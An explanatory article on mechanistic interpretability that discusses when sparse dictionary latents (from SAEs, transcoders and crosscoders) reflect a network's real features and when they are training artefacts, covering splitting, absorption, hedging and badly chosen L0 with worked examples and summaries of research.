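# Telling a model's features from artefacts of sparse approximation

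## Sparse approximations and what counts as a feature of the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by identifying which quantities it computes internally and how each one leads to the next. Much of their work relies on a second model, a sparse dictionary, trained to imitate some part of the network while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. They then interpret those units, called latents, as the network's concepts. It is often hard to tell whether a given latent describes the network or only the dictionary.

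A hypothetical network processes pictures of four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its later layers use colour and shape as two separate quantities. A researcher who trains a dictionary with four latents on the network's activations will probably get one latent per object. The "blue square" latent fires on every blue square and nothing else. Any human rater could easily label it, and it helps reproduce the activations perfectly, but no variable in the network corresponds to it. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) use this example to argue that a whole family of methods, which look for a model's features in its activations, may find features the model does not use.

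A latent like this is an artefact of how the researcher trained the dictionary, with no counterpart in the network. A model feature is a variable that the network represents and uses in its computation. To tell the two apart, we need to know something about what the dictionaries approximate.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector twice. An attention sublayer adds information from other tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time, adds the result of a nonlinear calculation. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Researchers call this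 running sum the residual stream. The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, including those in the residual stream, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay fixed.

The MLP consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It then multiplies its output vector by the resulting number and adds it to the residual stream. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated inputs, so interpretability researchers can't treat each neuron as standing for one thing.

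The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the practice, write the activation vector as

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i, \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^m,\quad m < d,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the present input and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the $d$ directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up a little of its neighbours. Sparsity makes this tolerable. When each feature is zero on most inputs, collisions are rare and a nonlinear readout can suppress the small ones. The survey gives the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout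 recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network's features could be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with its neurons, and the neurons would be just as polysemantic.

### Four kinds of dictionary

If the equation above is roughly right, the interpretability researcher has $h$ and wants the $f_i$ and $w_i$ back. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes the activations $z$ of its latents, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

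$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, which decides when the latent fires and how strongly. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which the latent writes into the reconstruction. There are usually far more latents than dimensions in $x$. Training minimises

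$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises total latent activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the $K$ largest latents on each input.

Nothing in that loss mentions what the network does with $x$ afterwards. A transcoder brings some of this in with a change of target. It has the same encoder and decoder, but $x$ is now the input of an MLP sublayer and the reconstruction term becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$, so the transcoder has to predict what the MLP will produce. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted this for a practical reason. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the influence of an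 early latent on a later one runs through thousands of neurons and changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ on the same token is

$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot e_j\bigr),$$

the activation of the early latent times the dot product of its decoder direction $d_i$ with the later latent's encoder direction $e_j$. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input. The dot product comes from the weights and holds for all inputs, so it describes the general wiring.

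Switching from SAEs to transcoders does not seem to make latents harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 latents from each method without knowing which method each came from, and found 41 of the transcoder's interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, transcoders matched or modestly beat SAEs of identical architecture in all six places where the two were compared.

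A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens the rule that a latent may write only to the layer where it reads. Its latents $z^k$ read the residual stream at layer $k$ and have a separate decoder for that layer's MLP output and for every later one, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ gathers contributions from all layers up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k} + b^{\ell}.$$

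Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are attractive because they can describe a computation with fewer latents. If several consecutive MLPs reinforce the same feature, one CLT latent can represent all of their contributions. When researchers replace a network's MLPs with transcoders or a CLT, they call the result a replacement model and trace computations through it instead of the original.

The crosscoder shares its latents across several places at once. Let $s$ range over those places, which may be the layers of one network or the same layer in two networks that a researcher wants to compare. Then

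$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_s W_{\text{enc}}^{s}\,x^{s} + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}^{s} = W_{\text{dec}}^{s}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{s}.$$

Each latent has a single activation but one decoder direction per place, and the relative sizes of those directions indicate where the latent matters.

### Sparsity and error

Two numbers accompany almost every dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and lower means sparser. Training usually penalises the sum of activations, as in the loss above, because a plain count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Reconstruction error is the gap between the dictionary's output and the true activation, often as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

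$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2}.$$

Zero is perfect. One is no better than always guessing the mean $\bar{y}$, and a bad enough approximation can score above one.

Researchers also measure error by putting $\hat{y}$ back into the running network in place of $y$ and recording how much worse the network predicts the next token, or how far its output probabilities shift (measured by KL divergence). A popular measure, "loss recovered", can mislead because it compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activations altogether, which is so large that almost any reconstruction scores well. In an example from a reader of *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running collection of research notes, the intact network has a loss of 2, the network with an SAE inserted has a loss of 3, and the network with its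 activations deleted has a loss of 13. The SAE has "recovered" about 90% of the loss but badly degrades the model. Bushnaq prefers to ask how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as well as the degraded one. In the best case he knew of when he wrote, an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, the answer was a tenth of the compute used to train the original.

### Three things a latent may capture

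"Feature" has at least three meanings in the literature. A latent may track a regularity in the input data, such as text or images, that exists whatever network processes the data. It may mark a direction that accounts for variance in the activations, so that the dictionary would reconstruct them less well without it. Or it may match a variable that earlier layers of the network compute and later layers use. *Model feature* means only the third. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses "feature" in a similar sense, for a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model.

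In another hypothetical network from Chughtai and Bushnaq, a regularity of the data, the direction that explains most variance and the variables in the computation are all different. The network computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Every pair $(x, y)$ in the data falls on a complicated one-dimensional curve, but the network doesn't use this fact and handles the two numbers as independent. Position along the curve is a regularity of the data. The direction that explains most variance is the one along which the curve extends furthest, in general a mix of $x$ and $y$. The variables in the computation are $x$ and $y$. A dictionary could assign each latent to a short stretch of the curve and reconstruct the activations very well without showing that the network handles $x$ and $y$ separately.

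Real data contain many such curves. A finite network cannot learn to use every statistical relationship in its training text, but the relationships it doesn't use still affect its activations, because activations are transformed inputs.

The usual tests of a latent differ in how directly they show that it is a feature in the computational sense. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe (a classifier that predicts a named property from the activations) supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour. A readable description of when a latent fires does not establish that the network uses it, and on several common evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely moved from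 random initialisation score close to fully trained ones.

### Why activations alone may not be enough

Chughtai and Bushnaq generalise from these cases. They define features of the activations as the set that describes a layer's statistics most compactly (one could measure this in bits), and features of the model as the set that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few connections and separate modules for separate jobs. SAE training optimises for something like the compact description, while interpretability researchers want the simple graph. They claim that the two sets need not coincide, and that examining one layer's activations in isolation cannot show whether they do.

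Suppose the activations trace a curve through a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents will divide the curve into tiny segments, with a few latents active at a time. The network might instead use 100 directions, coarser than the SAE's over most of the curve but much finer on some stretch that matters downstream. The activations contain no information about where the network needs precision, so the SAE can't place its latents accordingly. Similar tiling occurs in practice. SAEs on the earliest activations of GPT-2 small find a family of latents that tile the curve on which the model encodes token position.

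The coloured shapes illustrate the same point for combinations. A dictionary of four combined objects needs one active latent per picture, while a dictionary of two colours and two shapes needs two. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations, and changing its strength probably will not change that. In other cases the penalty favours separate features. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, with every pairing counted as an object, the combined dictionary would need nine active latents and the separate one only six, so a well-tuned SAE would return colours and shapes. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge this in the discussion under their post. They worry that SAE training favours the dictionary with the lower L0 in both cases, while the network need not represent the pictures that way.

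In their most technical example, an MLP with ten neurons learns to approximate $x^2$. Its output weights combine the ten activations along the one direction that gives a good approximation and ignore the nine directions perpendicular to it. Decomposing the activations returns several directions, probably not including the one the output uses. With a single circuit, this is easy to fix by checking the output weights. But if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons in overlapping groups, every function adds its own unused directions, and these also cluster around recognisable subtasks. A researcher who looks at the inputs that activate them most would find plausible themes that only ever partly make sense.

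On this view, the solution is to give the decomposition more information: a correct guess about how the network structures its computation, activations or gradients from several layers, or the weights themselves. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) partly takes the last approach, with a method that learns activation features and weight components together and describes each weight component by the features it reads and writes. Transcoders and crosscoders already use more than one site in the network, and Chughtai and Bushnaq count them as steps in the right direction, but they don't fully solve the problem. A commenter pointed out, and Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, that if an MLP merely rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder can still learn segments of the curve and predict the rotated segments from them.

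### Does the dictionary have to match?

Other commenters under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* thought the title was too strong. One argued that SAEs are valuable mostly because they give people a basis they can read. On this argument, the network does not compute in human concepts anyway, so the researcher's job is to translate, and a good translation need not be unique. Learning that a network represents red things and square things is informative even if the SAE reports "red square" where the network represents the two separately. The SAE also loses little information about the computation, since the influences of "red square" and "red circle" should add up to the influence of "red" when those are the only red things.

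Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this defence applies equally to the network's raw coordinates, its neurons and residual-stream entries. These reproduce the activations with no error, and every linear feature is some combination of them, yet nobody can interpret the network from them. The whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from how later layers use the activations, so a method that leaves this for afterwards has not done much. The commenter accepted the comparison but maintained that there is a large difference between knowing which human concepts a network represents and knowing none of them.

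Both sides have a point, and which one matters depends on what the dictionary is for. A latent that fires on red squares detects them whatever the network does with them, and that may be enough for many monitoring purposes. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt even this, since a latent without a clean causal role can mislead whoever relies on it. The mismatch between the dictionary and the network's own variables causes problems when the dictionary is used for prediction. If the network is given a blue triangle, its colour variable may respond to the blue as usual, but the four-latent dictionary has no latent for blue on its own, and its sums over known objects don't cover a new one. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument isn't conclusive, and point to the "may be" in their title.

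Bushnaq has since gone further and questioned the assumption that a single dictionary of the model's features exists at all. He imagines a language model with directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Directions for fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, also span this subspace. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction to work with the size of animals and houses alike. The activation vector equals both the weighted sum of the animal directions and the weighted sum of the attribute directions, so adding the two sums gives twice the activation vector. Halving all the coefficients corrects the total, but then no latent has the value that any circuit reads, and each circuit gains spurious links to the other set.

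A critic objected that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a name for a bundle of them. Bushnaq replied that a circuit that reads the elephant direction would look like a tangle of fifty connections in a graph of attributes, so such a graph explains the circuit badly. He guesses that networks commonly work this way but hasn't shown it. If they do, even a perfect SAE could recover only part of what the network uses.

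### Representation and computation

Artefacts are a more serious problem for transcoders than for SAEs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, observes that the move from SAEs to transcoders in 2024 was a move from modelling representation to modelling computation, and that he and others underrated the change at the time. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. If its latents are legible and add up to the activations, that description is valid, even if the network's computation is awkward to describe in those terms. Olah worries less about this than Chughtai and Bushnaq do, largely because he is judging a smaller claim about what information is present, not how the network uses it.

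Using a transcoder implies the larger claim that the MLP produced this output because these latents fired. That claim can be false even when the dictionary is legible and has a low error. A transcoder can match an MLP on the training data by steps the MLP never takes, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different procedures. For instance, it may have a latent that memorises one repeated input, which the network treats like any other. Such a transcoder may then behave differently from the network on unfamiliar inputs, where an explanation would be most useful. Olah thinks this problem is somewhat limited, because a transcoder has to produce the correct output after a single nonlinear step and there are only so many ways to do that. Similarly, two sorting programs would have less room to differ if they had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation.

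Olah divides complaints about dictionaries into mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns whether the approximation computes its output by the same steps as the network, and simplicity, which concerns whether it expresses those steps in the cleanest form. A dictionary that represents a smooth, many-dimensional feature as hundreds of separate latents fails on simplicity, because its description is accurate but hard to understand. Olah calls this kind of failure a tax and considers unfaithfulness more serious, though he expects unfaithfulness to come in degrees. Many cases involve both problems. A transcoder with latents for "blue square" and the other three combinations of colour and shape gives the right output on every familiar picture, but it is clumsy, and it is also unfaithful because it looks up objects where the network combines two properties. Olah asked readers to treat all of this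 as they would remarks at a lab meeting.

### Why a low error leaves the dictionary open

The coloured shapes also show why reconstruction alone cannot identify the model's features. Write the activation for a blue square as $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. A dictionary with the decoder directions $c_{\text{blue}}, c_{\text{red}}, s_{\text{square}}, s_{\text{circle}}$ reproduces the activations for all four pictures with zero error. So does a dictionary whose four directions are the four colour-shape sums. More generally, if a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, and those directions span the space, infinitely many settings of $z$ give the same $\hat{x}$. The sparsity term, the size of the dictionary, the training data and the random starting point determine which solution the SAE learns. Classical theorems that guarantee a unique sparse answer take the directions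 as given, but an SAE has to learn those too.

Reconstruction error can also fall for reasons unrelated to the network's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map to correct the output. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did (a lower KL divergence), although their FVU remained substantially higher. Adding more correction terms lowered the FVU but did not change the KL divergence. This suggests that some of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

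Measuring the gap between a good reconstruction and the right dictionary requires a network whose units are known beforehand. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one in *Sparse Transformer*. It is a five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP may be active on a token. The MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which SAEs and transcoders are meant to recover. On the middle layer, the SAE reached a normalised error of 0.038, which most researchers would accept. The team then looked for the decoder direction closest to each true vector and found an average cosine similarity of 0.465. A perfect match would score 1, and the best of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score roughly 0.24. The transcoder did better on both measures, with an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.709.

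This is a small model of an unusual design, and its later layers could conceivably use combinations of neurons, in which case single neurons are not quite the right features to check against. But the test also made the task easier for the dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues gave both of them exactly as many latents as the layer has neurons, and let exactly as many latents fire at once as neurons do. Nobody knows how many features an ordinary network has or how many are active at once.

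## How the sparsity target distorts the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A researcher who trains an SAE on an ordinary network has to guess both the number of latents and the L0. These choices affect how closely the latents match the model's features. Research on SAEs has identified four ways the match fails: splitting, absorption, hedging, and the mixing caused by a badly chosen L0. Much of the evidence comes from a small group around David Chanin at University College London. The group usually trains SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features are known, then looks for the same pattern in language models.

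### Splitting

Splitting is the mildest of the four. A feature that has one latent in a small dictionary often has several narrower latents in a larger one, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a simple case in Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One SAE had separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L".

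The sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason it favoured "blue square" over separate latents for colour and shape. If feature A always occurs with exactly one of two special cases, B or C, the sparser dictionary has only the latents "A plus B" and "A plus C". The encoder directions are accurate, since each latent fires on exactly one special case. But each decoder direction writes A along with the special case, and no latent represents A on its own.

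To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues used sparse probes, which are classifiers that use at most $k$ latents. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They counted another split whenever allowing one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs had more splits. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, because a person can easily find both L latents and use them together.

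*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against the hope that researchers could find basic units by training larger and larger dictionaries until the latents stop splitting. Leask and colleagues move latents between SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching, to show that an SAE's list of units is incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the decoder directions of an SAE and found that latents from a large SAE often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Earlier work with meta-SAEs, which Chanin and colleagues cite, broke a latent for "Einstein" into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

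Some latents in a larger dictionary are compounds, like the "blue square" latent, rather than finer parts of what the smaller dictionary found. But a meta-SAE also has a sparsity target, so its pieces are another possible description and not necessarily the variables the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for basic units by another method or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

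### Absorption

Splitting is harder to notice when the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose feature A is "starts with S" and feature B is its special case, the word "short". Their directions $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A is active alone on 30% of inputs, A and B are active together on 10%, and neither is active on the remaining 60%.

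The true dictionary has a latent for A that reads and writes $a$, and a latent for B that reads and writes $b$. In the false dictionary, the A latent still writes $a$ but reads $a - b$, and the B latent still reads $b$ but writes $a + b$. On an input with both features, the false A latent's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((a-b)\cdot(a+b)\bigr) = 0$.

| Input | Share of inputs | True code: A, B | False code: A, B | Output of both dictionaries |
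|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | $0$ |
| A alone | 30% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | $a$ |
| A and B | 10% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | $a + b$ |

Both dictionaries reproduce every input exactly. The mean L0 of the true code is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$, and that of the false code is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.4$. All the active latents have the value 1, so the penalty in the training loss is the same as L0 here, and the two losses are

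$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} = 0 + 0.5\lambda, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{false}} = 0 + 0.4\lambda .$$

The false code has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$. A weaker penalty makes the advantage smaller but never reverses it.

Training can also move from the true code to the false one without the loss rising along the way. Let the A latent's encoder direction be $a - \delta b$ and the B latent's decoder direction be $b + \delta a$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (true) to 1 (false). Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the penalty is $\lambda(0.5 - 0.1\delta)$. Chanin and colleagues prove in general that, within this family of dictionaries, the penalty falls at a rate set by how often the two features occur together. Many SAEs keep their decoder directions at length one, which raises the penalty on the combined latent slightly because it has to activate at $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct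 $a + b$. The false code's penalty is then about $0.44\lambda$, still less than the true code's $0.5\lambda$.

This is called absorption because the B latent has absorbed part of A. The general latent (A) keeps the correct decoder direction, but its encoder direction is wrong, so it misses a quarter of the inputs that contain A. For the special latent (B), only the decoder direction is wrong. Absorption can't be detected from reconstruction error, even when the SAE runs inside the network, because the output is the same with or without it.

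Trained SAEs behave as the calculation predicts. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only when another did, the SAE learned the false code for that pair but still recovered the other two perfectly.

The gaps are not always complete. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired weakly on the shared inputs (at 0.22, against 1.00 when the feature occurred alone), because the combined latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, which the general latent has to correct. Partial absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the special case occurred without the general feature 5% of the time, absorption was weaker but still present, with the general latent firing at 0.67 on shared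 inputs.

### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real network using the first letter of a word, a property whose correct value is never in doubt. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a couple of solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the residual stream at that word, trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, and compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to it. They did this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

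No SAE matched the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, recall tended to be high and precision low.

One of the latents with gaps, number 6510 in a layer-3 SAE, fires on most words that start with S and reaches an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction to the reconstruction.

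A word latent could overlap with the letter direction without the overlap having any effect. To test this, the team set latent 1085 to zero and measured the change in the network's score for the correct letter relative to the average wrong one. The change was much larger than for any other latent, but it almost vanished when they repeated the experiment with the probe direction removed from latent 1085's decoder direction. So the network does use the "starts with S" direction on this word, and the SAE has placed it in a latent that would naturally be labelled "short". This is much stronger evidence than a missed firing alone, which might only show that the network represents the word differently.

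The absorption rate extends this test to many words. For each letter, the team collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's latents for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

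Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The thresholds came from inspecting the data by hand, so the exact rates are only rough estimates. They are probably too low, because the measure ignores words on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to another token.

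The calculation above requires only a general feature and a special case that often occur together, and language has many such pairs. It does not depend on spelling, which is unusually tidy in that every word has exactly one first letter.

### Hedging

Widening the dictionary makes absorption worse, but a dictionary with too few latents has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a feature has no latent of its own, parts of it end up in the latents of correlated features.

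The A-and-B example needs only one change, a dictionary with a single latent. The clean choice is to represent A and ignore B. The latent then writes $a$ whenever A is present, misses $b$ on 10% of inputs, and has a mean squared error of 0.1. Now let the latent tilt towards $b$. If it reads and writes the same unit vector $l$, the error on input $x$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. With $l = \cos\theta\, a + \sin\theta\, b$, the average error is

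$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

The error is smallest at $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent points along $a + 0.3b$ and the error is 0.07. This latent is slightly wrong on every input, but many small mistakes add up to less squared error than a few large ones. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these same proportions and found that adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum. The latent fires on 40% of inputs whether or not it is tilted, so the tilt does not increase L0.

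Hedging therefore comes from the reconstruction term and would occur even without a sparsity penalty. It affects both the encoder and decoder directions of a latent. In a trained single-latent SAE with another pair of nested features, the component of the special case was about a quarter the size of the main one in both directions.

The distortion also occurs without a hierarchy between features. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on two features. When the features tended to occur together and the sparsity penalty was weak, the latent for one feature included a positive component of the other. A strong penalty prevented this, because the mixed latent would also have fired on inputs that contained only the other feature. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the other feature, which a stronger penalty did not remove. With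 a second latent, the SAE learned both features correctly in both cases.

Nobody can read off how much a language model's SAE hedges, since the missing features are unknown. The team's solution was to add latents and watch the old ones change. They took an SAE with $L$ latents, added 64 new ones, and continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same text. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions in the decoder direction of old latent $i$. The hedging degree is

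$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Bigl(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\Delta_i\rVert\Bigr),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new decoder directions and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space of 64 random ones. If the old latents had contained nothing of the newly represented features, the difference should be near zero. The measure uses decoder directions because, when a new latent absorbs part of an existing general one, it is the general latent's encoder that changes.

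In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b, hedging declined with width but never reached zero. It was far greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel". Hedging is expected between these two because "rel" mainly serves to link style sheets.

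The largest SAE tested was still small compared with SAEs that have millions of latents, so the trend is weak evidence of how much hedging remains in those. Some probably remains, because even very wide SAEs appear to miss features.

### The wrong L0

A dictionary can be wide enough for every feature and still fail if too few latents may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of features that are actually active, and that an SAE forced below it will learn wrong directions. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, plotting reconstruction error against it and preferring whichever method has the lower curve.

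To see why, suppose the SAE in the two-feature example has two latents but only one may fire on any input. The true dictionary must leave out either $a$ or $b$ when both are present, so its mean squared error is 0.1. The false dictionary, with directions $a$ and $a + b$, has no error. A limit that is too tight therefore gives the false dictionary better reconstruction as well as the sparsity advantage it already has under an ordinary penalty.

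Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a small case of this kind that the true dictionary does not minimise the error. They also prove that it isn't a local minimum, so an SAE that starts from the true dictionary will drift away from it. They demonstrated the drift on five features, of which two were active on average, using a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch and so can have a fractional L0. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. At 1.8, even when they started it from the correct solution, the latents took on a component of the one feature that correlated with the others. The sign of the component matched the sign of the correlation, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

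Negative components could be very common in language. Most topics are unrelated, so a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

On data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had errors in every latent. One trained at an L0 of 18 also mixed features but kept many latents correct. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 recovered.

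An SAE built from the true directions and restricted to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. Anyone who compared the two on the usual plot of sparsity against error would discard the SAE with the true directions.

Wrong directions of this kind affect both the encoder and the decoder, at least in the proof, where a latent has the same direction in each. The measurements in the trained examples are of the decoder directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the effect a version of hedging, caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents overall.

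### Choosing L0 without the answer

For real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs no knowledge of the true features. If latents share bits of the same features, their decoder directions $d_i$ should overlap more than they need to. For $n$ latents, the average overlap is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

The overlap between latents was lowest at the true L0 in the synthetic data, and at roughly the true L0 when the features themselves overlapped slightly. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with 32,768 latents, the overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

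That conclusion seems plausible, but the figure of 200 is uncertain. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, single latents classified best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, although that team warned against treating these ranges as optimal. The SAEs came from different sources, and a task that relies on one latent may well favour a different L0 from tasks that allow several.

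There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to become cleaner and others worse, which suggests that this value was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, degraded less at high L0.

The measure also relies on the network's real features being close to perpendicular. If a model has similar directions for "elephant" and "rhinoceros" because it uses the similarity, the correct dictionary will also have some overlap, so the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

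### A larger test with known features

A model with five or fifty perpendicular features is much simpler than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales the same approach up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do, with a few common features and many rare ones. More than 10,000 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a more specific feature can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. The whole set also has weaker correlations, and on average 34 features are active at once.

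Five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, were trained at L0 values from 15 to 45. Each latent was then paired with the true feature closest to its decoder direction and scored as a detector of that feature. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout could therefore recover nearly all of the information, but the SAEs didn't learn the right directions without labels.

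Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how well an SAE matched the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but matched the true features less well. Their more flexible encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

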